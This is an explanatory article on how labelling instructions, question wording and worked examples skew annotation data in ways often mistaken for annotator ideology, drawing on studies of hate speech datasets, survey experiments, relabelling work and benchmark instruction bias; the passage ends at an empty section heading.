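# Labelling instructions and task framing as a source of bias mistaken for annotator ideology

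## How a label is made, and two explanations for a skewed one

Data annotation means attaching labels to texts, images or other items so that a machine-learning system can learn to label new ones. Annotators are often crowd workers who earn a small fee on an online platform. The requester, a researcher or company that needs the labels, designs the task, writes its instructions and pays the annotators. A hate speech filter, for instance, learns from thousands of social media posts that annotators have marked "hateful" or "not hateful", and it reproduces whatever patterns those labels contain.

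Annotators sometimes flag jokes about one group and pass similar jokes about another, or call a third of a sample hateful when a different team called a fifth of it hateful. One explanation for such a skew is that the annotators' own values, especially their politics, influenced their answers. The other is that the requester's definition, examples or task screen pushed the answers that way and would have done so with different annotators. Both causes can produce identical labels, but fixing the first requires recruiting other annotators, while fixing the second requires rewriting the instructions.

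### From a post to a training label

A post that reads "These people move in and the whole street goes downhill" contains no slur, threat or named group. Whether it is labelled hateful in a dataset depends on a series of decisions, and the requester makes most of them before any annotator sees the post.

The requester first has to find posts. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 drew on keyword searches. A search for slurs would miss the post about the street and bring in a lot of cruder material, so the search terms affect how much hate there is to find before anyone labels a post.

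The next step is to choose a definition. Of the 135 datasets, 71 took theirs from earlier work, 41 came with a new one and 23 reported none. Wang and colleagues found that 60% of the reported definitions specify the basis of the hate, such as a group identity, and 36% refer to intent. An annotator labelling the street post has to guess whether the writer meant to insult anyone if the definition depends on intent, but has to decide who "these people" are if it depends on contempt for a group. The same annotator could reasonably label the post hateful under one definition and not under the other.

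The requester also chooses the possible answers. If the only options are "hateful" and "not hateful", an annotator who finds the post nasty but short of hateful must overstate or understate that judgment. A third option, "offensive", would let the annotator record it. The guideline consists of the definition, the rules for applying it and a few worked examples. Framing is a wider term that covers everything in the task's presentation that can change the answer while the post stays the same, including layout, order, added context and stated purpose.

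*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes one such task in detail. The researchers took 3,000 English-language tweets and wrote a tutorial that defined hate speech and offensive language and showed example tweets containing one, both or neither. Annotators could reopen the definitions at any time. The team built five versions of the screen, including one that listed all the options together. They hired 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, gave each person up to 50 tweets, and collected three labels per tweet on every version. Other requesters add a test that annotators must pass before their work counts.

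Three annotators do not always agree, so most requesters combine their answers into one label. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the most common method is the majority vote, used for 48 datasets, which gives the post the label that most annotators chose. Requesters brought in extra annotators for 27 datasets, settled disputes in meetings for eight, and threw out the disputed posts for nine. For a few datasets, they set some other threshold for the positive label. Suppose that 30% of all available annotators would call the street post hateful, and that three of them, drawn at random, label it. A majority vote then returns "hateful" about 22% of the time. If the requester lets a single "hateful" vote decide, the figure rises to about 66%, even though nobody's opinion of the post has changed.

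Last, a developer trains a model on the resulting labels. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, using labelled examples of one task. Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on 2,250 of their tweets and kept the other 750 for testing. They skipped aggregation and trained on all three labels for each tweet, which preserves a two-to-one split that a majority vote would erase. Chatbot developers use human judgements in a related way, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare or rate a language model's answers, and the developer then trains the model to give the kind of answer the annotators preferred.

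### Annotators' values or the requester's framing

There is evidence for both explanations. Annotators with different politics label some material differently, and Kern and colleagues found that rearranging the screen alone changed the share of tweets marked as hate speech. Both explanations can also be true at once, because a vague definition leaves more room for personal values than a precise one. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, a short review with no experiment of its own, Gautam and Srinath (2024) point out that instructions can prime annotators for or against particular content, and that what annotators learn early in a task can weigh too heavily in later judgements. On that account, the requester introduces the bias by influencing how annotators judge the material.

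Researchers have nonetheless tended to look at the annotators first. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) criticised earlier work on biased labels for this in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. They spent several weeks observing work at two image-annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and held 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. In Sofia, a client had emailed a list of categories for faces in photographs, with two sexes, four age bands and seven ethnicities, including "Caucasian", "Latino" and "Afroamerican". The annotator who managed the project found the sorting easy because the email contained all the information he needed. In Buenos Aires, a team had to invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, which was unusual, and its quality analyst described the job as guessing what the client would value most.

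Nearly all the workers in Sofia were refugees from the Middle East, and surveying their opinions would be a poor way to find out why the face dataset has seven ethnicities. However, Miceli and colleagues studied firms with on-site supervisors, and chose them partly because the hierarchy would be easy to see. A crowd worker at home has no manager to ask. The written guideline may therefore matter more, or the worker may rely more on their own judgement, and we can't tell which from fieldwork in an office.

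In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) object to the same habit in work on benchmarks that test how well models understand language. They argue that many biases in these datasets begin with the examples in the instructions, though researchers often trace them to the annotators' writing style or background knowledge. These biases are recurring word patterns, so the paper is evidence about where researchers look for a cause but has little bearing on ideology.

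Part of the reason for the habit is practical. A crowdsourced dataset may have hundreds of annotators, but it usually has one guideline. At the end of a task, a researcher can ask the annotators for their age, gender and party and compare labels between groups. The researcher can't measure the guideline's effect this way, because every annotator read the same one and there are no labels made under a different guideline for comparison.

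*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a hate speech study of TikTok comments, shows how naturally researchers come to worry about annotators. It used six annotators, all resident in Germany, and notes as a limitation that political leanings may affect how people read anti-immigrant content. It recommends that future replications consider screening annotators by political orientation. This is reasonable advice and takes only one more survey question, whereas checking a guideline requires a second guideline and a second round of paid work.

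Most published datasets, though, lack even the survey. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets report nothing about who the annotators were, and only three report the annotators' political leanings. Anyone who blames the lean of an existing hate speech dataset on its annotators' politics is therefore nearly always guessing what those politics were.

Another, less practical reason is probably that the person best placed to suspect a guideline is often the person who wrote it, and a definition tends to look like plain description to its author. It can look that way to annotators too. Those whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed mostly regarded their clients' categories as self-evident.

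### Level, gap and disagreement

Complaints about skewed labels often confuse three measurements. One is the level, or positive rate, which is the share of items that receive a given label. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, the positive rate for hate speech was 26.8% when all the options shared one screen. A level is skewed if it is higher or lower than some comparison, which needs to be stated.

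Nobody has a true rate of hate speech against which to compare a set of labels. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, hold that people's beliefs about what is hateful differ and that there is "no single objective truth" behind them. Kern and colleagues leave the point open. They write that if a true label exists, the effects of layout are noise around it, but if the labels from different layouts are equally valid, the researcher has changed the concept that the labels measure. "Bias" in a set of labels therefore means a systematic shift in one direction when the annotators or the framing change. This definition does not assume that a neutral label exists, and it excludes careless slips that follow no pattern.

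The group gap is the difference in positive rate between two groups of annotators who label comparable items under the same guideline. For example, Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic.

Disagreement occurs when two people give the same post different labels. It can be high even when there is no gap between groups, and annotators can agree completely even when the level is far from what another guideline would have produced. Three invented datasets show how these measurements can vary separately. In each, 100 posts receive one label from a member of group A and one from a member of group B.

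| Invented dataset | A marks hateful | B marks hateful | Positive rate | Group gap | Posts with differing labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition, applied alike | 40 | 40 | 40% | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| Groups apart | 20 | 40 | 30% | 20 points | 20 | 0.55 |
| Same rate, different posts | 30 | 30 | 30% | none | 24 | 0.43 |

The dataset with the highest positive rate has no gap or disagreement among its annotators. Surveying them would reveal nothing, even if a narrower definition would have halved the rate.

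Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. In the bottom row the two groups give the same label to 76 of the 100 posts. But each group calls 30% of posts hateful, and two people labelling at random at that rate would both say "hateful" on 9% of posts and both say "not hateful" on 49%, so they would agree on 58% without reading anything. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was available above chance:

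kappa = (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.43

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with the expected disagreement calculated from all the labels pooled. It can be used with many annotators and with missing labels. For the bottom row, alpha is 1 − 0.24 / 0.42, again 0.43.

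Correcting for chance can sharply lower an agreement score. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 20 annotators gave their personal view of 200 posts and agreed an average of 73.9% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for larger groups, was only 0.20. A high coefficient is evidence that annotators applied the same reading of the task, though requesters sometimes treat it as proof of good data. The annotators may all have got that reading from the guideline, and a kappa of 1 is possible at any positive rate above 0% and below 100%.

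Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that 42.6% of all annotator disagreement in the hate speech dataset HateXplain was over whether a post was "hate" or "offensive". They take this as a sign that annotators set different thresholds for hate. Two of the models they trained reached about 80% accuracy on posts where annotators had agreed and about 58% where they had not, so the disagreement also affects how a filter classifies posts. Their title attributes the dispute to values. A guideline that did not define the boundary between offensive and hateful posts would produce the same concentration of disputes, and the remedy they propose, a change in annotation design, fits that explanation at least as well.

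Annotators may also misunderstand the task. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, examined a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. They fitted a small set of readable rules to predict each annotator's labels, then compared these rules with a set fitted to expert labels. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had been harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. These annotators look unusually strict in the raw labels, but Oesterling and colleagues conclude that they had misread the task and were judging the whole exchange.

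That conclusion depends on accepting the experts' reading. An annotator who understood the task but thought no reply could make such an exchange safe might leave much the same labels. Other annotators marked replies unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. Oesterling and colleagues attribute those labels to the policy, which did not make clear whether changing the subject was an adequate response. They also concede that an ambiguous policy is often hard to distinguish from a difference in values, because whoever clarifies the wording has to choose whose understanding of it to adopt.

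## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Survey researchers measured the effects of wording long before anyone paid crowd workers to label tweets. In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should forbid them. According to CBS News, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Not allowing a speech and forbidding it mean the same thing, so the figures should match. If the two groups were alike, at least 21 people in every 100 would have said no to both questions, and so would have been counted as opposing free speech or supporting it depending on which question they were asked.

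Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran experiments with the same two words in the 1970s and reported them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). *Variationen der Permissivität* describes a German replication in which the answers again depended on the verb. A pollster who had used only one version would have concluded that either three quarters or barely half of Americans wanted to silence opponents of democracy, without seeing that the number depended on the wording.

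Rugg thought the word "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). On this account, people drew on their own values whichever question they heard, and the verb affected which values came to mind. Wording effects may also vary with the audience. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, explain one such effect by cultural values. Wording and values are therefore not always rival explanations, since a question can only bring out a value that the person already holds.

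Much like someone answering a pollster, an annotator works out what the question means, recalls whatever seems relevant, weighs it, and fits the resulting judgement to the available options. An annotator asked whether the post about the street going downhill is hateful may think mostly about the contempt in "these people", but if asked whether a forum should delete it, may think about the writer, who used no slur and would lose a post. If the only options are yes and no, the annotator may also want to be more certain before agreeing that the post should be deleted than before agreeing that it is hateful. The label can change at any of these steps without the annotator's opinions changing.

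### Features and violations

Many rules prohibit things that have a particular feature. A forum may ban comments that contain obscene language. To find violations, a requester can ask annotators a factual question, whether a comment contains obscene language, or a normative one, whether it breaks the forum's rule. Since the rule depends only on that feature, both questions should identify the same violations.

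Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people judge the same item differently when asked the factual question of whether it has certain features than when asked the normative question of whether it breaks a rule. The researchers wrote four fictional rules, modelled on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. Each rule listed three features, and an item broke the rule if it had any of them. For each rule they collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people answered the factual questions about each item, and 20 others answered the normative one. The researchers recruited 3,373 participants in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

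People who got the factual questions never saw the rule. They answered yes or no for each of the three features, and the researchers counted the item as a violation for that person if any answer was yes. People who got the normative question read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision.

| Rule | Features that break it | Extra violations when annotators judged features |
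|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

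In all four settings, the factual questions yielded more violations on average, but the size of the effect varied a lot and was small for the setting closest to hate speech. Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately and found a significant difference between the two ways of asking for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. At their 5% threshold, chance alone could produce a significant difference for up to 5% of items. So although the average for the comments shifted modestly, the item tests don't identify particular comments that the wording affected.

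In most of the settings, the wording of the question changed the labels more for disputed items. Among meals for which at least 20% of the feature-based labels disagreed with the rest, 63.3% received significantly different labels. This fits the idea that wording matters mainly when the answer is unclear. For example, few people would find a dress code violation in a photograph of a man in a full suit, however the question was phrased.

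Arithmetic could explain part of the gap, because three questions give an annotator three chances to say yes. If annotators wrongly said yes to each question 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of items with none of the features would be counted as violations. But this doesn't easily explain why the normative group also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Some of that group may have left a feature unmarked to stay consistent with the verdict they had just given, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

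The violation rate did not change significantly when annotators assessed the features before giving a verdict instead of afterwards. Going through the features one by one therefore doesn't seem to make people harsher if they know that a rule depends on the answer. The researchers also gave a new group the factual questions along with their purpose, for instance that the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". This group's answers still differed significantly from the normative ones. For meals and dogs, adding the purpose had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that people answering factual questions simply lacked background.

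Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators gave the benefit of the doubt when they judged violations. A mistake about whether someone broke the dress code could harm that person, whereas a mistake about whether a skirt is short is only a wrong description. This is one interpretation, and the researchers did not test it directly. It fits the pattern of close calls turning into "no violation". It also resembles Rugg's explanation of his own result, because in both cases the phrasing reminds people that a yes would be bad for someone else.

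However, the labels on a subsample did not differ significantly when the team asked annotators in the normative task whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated it. This rewording is the closest parallel to "forbid" and "allow". It may have had less effect because Rugg's respondents were deciding what the rule should be, whereas these annotators only had to apply a rule they were given.

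Balagopalan and colleagues released the jobs for each version in successive batches and blocked people from doing a second version of the same rule, which kept the groups separate but did not assign people to them at random. They report that the effect remains after controlling for demographic differences, but they had data only on age and gender, and only for some participants. They also picked items for which at least one feature could arguably be present, so an ordinary stream of comments would contain fewer doubtful cases and probably show a smaller gap.

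### Why harsh labels look like harsh annotators

The difference carried over into models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, and a small language model, ALBERT, on either the feature-based labels or the normative ones. They tested each model on unseen items, counting the normative labels as correct. Models trained on the feature-based labels were less accurate and flagged more innocent items in all four settings. The average loss of accuracy was equivalent to the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

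For the forum comments, the researchers also compared the effect of changing the question with the effect of changing the model. Replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT, while keeping the feature-based labels, improved accuracy by 2.1%. Keeping ALBERT and switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5%. These figures are best treated as a rough comparison, because results for the comments varied considerably between training runs and not every statistical test of the difference reached significance.

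The accuracy figures depend on treating normative labels as the right answer. A model trained on one kind of label will usually do worse when tested on another, so a test against the feature-based labels might well have favoured the models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues justify their choice on the grounds that such systems are meant to reproduce the verdicts people would give. This is reasonable for a forum that wants its filter to behave like its moderators, but less obviously right for an organisation that distrusts its moderators and wants its rule applied exactly as written.

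Suppose a forum builds its filter from feature labels and finds that it deletes too much. The dataset has a single column, "violation", which does not show whether the annotators ever judged violations. The requester may attribute the high violation rate to annotators who are easily offended, and a survey showing that most of them are young or vote for the left would seem to confirm this. But a more conservative team given the same three questions might still produce a higher violation rate than it would have if it had judged violations directly.

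Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely train systems for normative use on the harsher factual labels, which are cheap and were collected for another purpose, although they say that the lack of disclosure makes this difficult to prove. Anyone who reuses such labels has to find out what the annotators were asked before drawing any conclusion about them.

The meals and dogs are useful evidence because they are so far from politics. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that prejudice against protected groups is unlikely to distort judgements about either, yet these settings had the largest gaps. A shift of 15 to 20 points in a setting like this shows that the question can change the answers substantially with little influence from ideology, though ideology may still matter when the items are about immigrants or religion.

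Wording may also affect some kinds of item more than others, which would look even more like prejudice. In a preliminary analysis of the comments, the rate of predicted violations differed between the two kinds of model by 13.5 points for comments that mention men and 14.6 points for comments that mention women. This difference of about one point is too small to support much of a conclusion, but the comparison is worth making because a larger difference would make a filter lean towards one group without any annotator intending it.

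### Asking for a view or for the application of a rule

Questions can also differ in whose standard the annotator is supposed to use. Röttger and colleagues call a guideline descriptive if annotators are meant to give their own view, and prescriptive if they are meant to apply one stated rule. They recommend that requesters choose deliberately between the two. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs a descriptive guideline, while a company enforcing a content policy needs a prescriptive one.

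Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently from Röttger and colleagues. For them, descriptive labels come from factual questions about an item's features, and the opposite is a normative label. They argue that both of the approaches Röttger and colleagues distinguish are descriptive in this sense, because neither asks annotators to judge whether a post violates a policy. This last point is open to dispute, because asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is close to asking whether it breaks a rule, especially if the annotator assumes that hate speech gets deleted. From here on, "descriptive" has only the meaning that Röttger and colleagues give it, and the other contrast is between factual and normative questions.

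To show how guidelines affect labelling, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 British crowd workers into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All of them labelled the same 200 tweets in the same order. One group had a descriptive guideline and answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another had a prescriptive guideline with detailed criteria and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Members of the prescriptive group agreed with each other 93.7% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, compared with 73.9% and 0.20 in the descriptive group.

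Röttger and colleagues chose difficult tweets, keeping only those from an existing hate speech dataset on which the original three annotators had split two to one. Even so, 20 people given a rulebook labelled them nearly uniformly. Agreement was low in the descriptive group, recruited from the same source, partly because those annotators were asked for their opinions. Their labels did in a sense show a moral divide, since the question was about their personal feelings, but a requester who had wanted a policy applied would have been wrong to blame the low agreement on the annotators.

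The experiment is less useful for judging whether a guideline makes labels more or less severe. Röttger and colleagues published agreement figures but no positive rates, and detailed criteria could have produced the same agreement whether the share of tweets labelled hateful rose, fell or stayed the same. They also didn't record annotators' politics, so the experiment can't show whether conservatives and liberals moved equally far towards the guideline's criteria.

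### When a definition changes little

The remaining 20 workers in that experiment, the control group, received a one-sentence definition instead of detailed criteria. Under this definition, a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it. The workers agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. Their agreement was no higher than that of people who had only given their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about.

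Röttger and colleagues conclude that the high agreement came from the detailed guidelines and not merely from a question about criteria. In the printed prompts, however, the group with detailed criteria also read a request for objective judgements and an instruction to disregard personal feelings, which the control group's prompt lacked. The criteria are still the likelier cause of such a large difference, since an instruction to be objective doesn't define the boundary between labels.

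Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested the effect of a definition more directly, using German tweets about the refugee crisis. Six of the researchers first labelled 541 tweets, with two of them labelling each tweet. They knew the definitions in the literature but still reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38. They then recruited 56 people and randomly gave each one of two surveys about the same 20 tweets. One survey showed Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet. The other gave no definition, so people answered according to their own understanding.

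| Judgement | Definition shown (25 people) | No definition (31 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet is hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Twitter should ban it | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Mean offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the definition had no effect. Judging by the p-values, the definition did not clearly change how many tweets people called hate speech or how offensive they found them. It also did not consistently improve agreement, and alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across all groups and questions. The tweets that many people called hateful with the definition were mostly the same ones that many people called hateful without it, with a correlation of 0.895.

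These results are weak evidence that definitions have no effect. People who saw the definition labelled tweets as hate speech at a rate almost eight percentage points lower, and a shift of that size would matter in a training set. With 25 people in one group and 31 in the other, Ross and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from chance. The correlation doesn't rule out a shift either, because it measures whether the two groups ranked the tweets in the same order. It would stay high if the definition had lowered every tweet's score by a similar amount.

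Support for a ban was nearly twice as high among participants who had seen the definition. They gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues infer that these participants brought their own opinions into line with the definition. A simpler explanation is that the definition changed the question. Twitter's definition lists things that users may not do, so someone who decides that a tweet falls under it has largely decided whether to ban it.

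People who were not shown the definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 17.6%. This resembles the benefit of the doubt that Balagopalan and colleagues observed, except that here no rule connected the description to the penalty. A requester who asked only about bans would have concluded that showing the definition made people far stricter, while one who asked only about hate speech would have found no clear change.

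One reason a definition has so little effect on what people call hateful may be that short definitions tend to repeat what people already believe and leave the hard part undefined. An annotator who reads that hate speech is "abusive" still has to decide whether a sneer about a neighbourhood is abuse. Longer lists can have the same fault. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the guidelines of 11 datasets of abusive language and found one with 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, including whether a tweet "uses a problematic hashtag". They classed another as unclear because its definition refers to the writer's perceived intent. Annotators have to fill these gaps with their own judgement, so any political differences between them could affect their labels here.

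A definition in a paper's appendix is therefore poor evidence that the annotators followed it. Wang and colleagues recorded a definition for most of the hate speech datasets they surveyed, but a sentence that explains the concept to readers may have given annotators hardly any help with a doubtful post.

### Narrower questions

If vague terms are the problem, a more specific question should help. Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues (2021, *Do You Think It's Biased?*) looked at this for news articles, which are hard to label because a reader's politics may affect what seems slanted. They collected 824 questions from 74 earlier studies of how people perceive media and condensed them to 48. Each of 663 American participants read one of 190 articles from across the political spectrum and answered all 48 questions about it on scales from −10 to 10.

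For each question, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that the readers of an article have in common. A high value means that the answer depends mostly on the article rather than on who is reading it. The value was 20% for "How biased is the article?" and 48% when participants rated how strongly the author opposed or supported a named person or issue. It was zero when they rated whether the article would affect another person's attitude, which a reader can only guess.

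The average answers varied too. On average, participants slightly disagreed with the statement "This article is biased" (mean −0.66), but their mean rating was 1.50 on a scale from not favouring a side to favouring one. A requester who split the ratings at zero to create labels would label the average article unbiased on the first measure and biased on the second.

The participants were fairly liberal on average, which may have influenced their ratings, but their politics alone can't explain why one question drew so much more agreement than another, because the same people answered every question. The study can't show how people would have answered a question on its own, since everyone saw all 48 questions, in random order, and may have adjusted some answers to fit others. Each article also had only three or four readers on average. Spinde and colleagues were comparing the reliability of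 questions, and a clean test of wording would have required giving different questions to different people.

The more reliable questions also measure something narrower than bias. Replacing "Is this biased?" with "Does the author support the president?" will produce more consistent labels, but a model trained on them will learn to detect support. This is not the same as bias, since an article can support a politician openly and fairly, or mislead readers about a topic without taking a recognisable side. Describing the model's output as "bias" therefore changes the meaning of the term without telling readers.

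### Relabelling under a revised guideline

Requesters who revise a guideline can also relabel old items and see how the labels change. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt* at Duolingo, a language-learning company that needs to match practice sentences to suitable characters in its app. Annotators mark whether a sentence implies that its speaker is, for example, male, a child, a parent or a vegetarian. The company had about 195,000 short texts in 22 languages, labelled under broad instructions that left a lot to personal judgement.

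To write better instructions, the team gave a language model samples of labelled sentences and had it summarise the patterns behind the labels. Language experts reviewed these summaries and combined them into one guideline for all languages. Some of the rules are not obvious. A speaker who says "I seldom go fishing" counts as a meat-eater, and so does one who says "I don't eat raw fish", because they may eat cooked fish. Someone who saw only the labels might think the annotators were biased against people who fish.

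The team then relabelled up to 3,000 texts per attribute in 11 languages and compared the old labels with the new ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.80 for "elderly" and 0.78 for "meat-eater", so most of those labels stayed the same. It was 0.12 for "child" and 0.33 for "serious", a label for sentences on grave or negative themes. For gender, agreement depended heavily on the language. Kappa for "male" was 0.91 in Japanese and 1.00 in Italian, but 0.03 in English and 0.07 in Chinese.

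Much of the trouble over gender came from sentences about partners. The old instructions did not specify whether to label a speaker who mentions a wife as male. Under the new guideline, annotators should not assume so without explicit support in the text, and "My wife is smart" is now labelled "adult" but not "male". Labels that treat everyone with a wife as a man could easily be mistaken for evidence of conservative views about marriage. The annotators may have made that assumption, but they made it where the instructions gave no rule. The company could remove its effect on the labels by adding a rule, without finding out what anyone thought about marriage.

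These kappas can't be generalised to the whole corpus, because Gao and colleagues oversampled texts whose labels the revised rules were likely to change. They ran a language model with an early version of those rules and picked about twice as many texts on which it disagreed with the old label as texts on which it agreed.

Other things changed along with the guideline. One annotator per language relabelled all the texts, so the difference between English and Japanese may partly reflect differences between the two annotators. Some revisions also corrected plain oversights, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the original annotator had not marked as vegetarian. Gao and colleagues do not report relabelling a matching set of texts under the old instructions, which would have shown how many labels change on a second look alone.

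## How examples in the instructions shape what workers produce

The influence of a guideline's worked examples is easiest to see when workers write new items instead of labelling existing ones, because researchers can compare the wording of the examples with that of the new items. Requesters often pay workers to write items for language model benchmarks. The instructions for MC-TACO, a benchmark that tests common sense about time, gave workers three sample questions about the length of events: "how long did Jack play basketball?", "how long did he do his homework?" and "how long did it take for him to get the Visa?"

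A worker who has to write many such questions can begin each one with "how long did" and add an event. This is quick and safe, because the requester has already shown that this form is acceptable and might reject an unusual question. If most workers do the same, a form that the requester may have chosen without much thought becomes the norm in the dataset. The requester then usually splits the questions into training and test sets, so the form is too common in both. Parmar and colleagues call this instruction bias.

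### Patterns in 14 benchmarks

Parmar and colleagues examined the instructions for 14 English-language benchmarks, most of which test question answering, and identified by hand a dominant pattern in each set of examples. They looked for recurring sequences of at least two words, merged those with similar meanings or overlapping words, and chose the most frequent. For the MC-TACO questions about duration, they broadened "how long did" to "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb, which also covered "how long was" and "how long does". They then searched the collected items for the same pattern.

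On average, 72.7% of a benchmark's instruction examples shared the dominant pattern, and so did 60.5% of the items that workers wrote. The average covers a wide range of cases:

| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples with it | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration) | "How long" + auxiliary verb | 3 of 3 | no training set | 87.6% |
| QUOREF | "What is the name" and variants | 4 of 11 | 57% | 60% |
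| DROP | "How many" + yards, points, years etc. | 7 of 10 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| ROPES | "Which" + auxiliary verb | 6 of 14 | 74.1% | 20.7% |
| HybridQA | "Which" + auxiliary verb | 5 of 17 | 25.7% | 15.1% |
| MultiRC | "What" + auxiliary verb | 1 of 7 | 38.4% | 41.5% |

QUOREF tests whether a model can work out which words in a passage refer to the same person or thing. Questions about this can take many forms, but about 36% of the examples in the instructions asked for a name. Among the questions workers wrote, the share rose to about 59%, so the workers amplified a pattern in the examples. Parmar and colleagues report this kind of amplification for five benchmarks.

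Some of the other rows are weaker evidence of copying. In MultiRC, the "dominant" pattern appears in a single example, and questions starting with "What is" or "What did" are so common in English that workers would have written many of them under any instructions. In ROPES, the pattern is more than three times as common in the training set as in the test set. If workers wrote both sets under the same instructions, something other than the examples must have caused much of that difference. The specific patterns in QUOREF, DROP and MC-TACO are better evidence than the average for all 14 benchmarks.

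Parmar and colleagues argue that the patterns don't simply reflect the tasks. Someone can ask about duration with "For how much time" or "What is the duration of", yet hardly any MC-TACO questions use these phrasings. QASC and HotpotQA both require a reader to combine several facts, but their dominant patterns differ, and each pattern matches the instructions for its dataset. But these comparisons don't rule out a common cause. A requester who finds "how long" the natural way to ask about duration will use it in the examples, and workers who never see those examples may find it just as natural.

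### Removing or replacing the examples

To test how examples in the instructions affect what people write, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in natural language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, MC-TACO's duration questions and QUOREF. Each task's instructions came in two versions, one with the examples and one without.

| Task | Pattern's share, with examples | Pattern's share, without | Different patterns, with examples | Different patterns, without |
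|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration) | 68% | 38% | 4 | 10 |
| QUOREF | 32% | 8% | 5 | 9 |

This comparison is the paper's main support for a causal reading. It also roughly indicates how much the examples added. Without examples, 38% of the students' questions already used "how long", whereas few students asked for a name until an example suggested it. However, ten students are a very small sample, and Parmar and colleagues do not report how they decided who saw which version. Graduate students who study language may also behave differently from people paid per question. Even with the examples, the students used both patterns less often than the crowd workers had, perhaps because they had only five questions to write and no reason to hurry.

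Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, varied the examples shown to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, who had to reword a sentence without changing its meaning. The researchers collected 200 paraphrases under each version of the task and let each worker take part only once. The initial instructions were the same for everyone, and workers saw the variation only after accepting the job, so they could not choose a version they liked.

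The standard instructions showed workers two sample paraphrases that changed both the vocabulary and the structure of the original. Another version showed two that changed only the vocabulary. The researchers scored each paraphrase on how much its word sequences differed from the original's, with higher scores meaning more change. Workers who saw the vocabulary-only examples mostly just substituted words, and their paraphrases averaged 55, compared with 68 for workers who saw the standard examples.

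Workers also made fewer mistakes after seeing the vocabulary-only examples. Jiang and colleagues judged 90% of their paraphrases correct, compared with 74% after the standard examples. A requester who checks only for errors would therefore prefer the examples that produce the narrower dataset. Changing the pay had much less effect. The variety score was 69 when workers earned a bonus for originality and 68 in the standard version, where they earned one for matching someone else's sentence.

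With no examples, variety was 63 and correctness 84%, and neither figure differed significantly from the standard version. The graduate students, by contrast, wrote in more varied ways without examples. Examples that all have the same form seem to narrow what people write, but examples that show a bigger change may not reduce variety and could even increase it.

### Why this inflates benchmark scores

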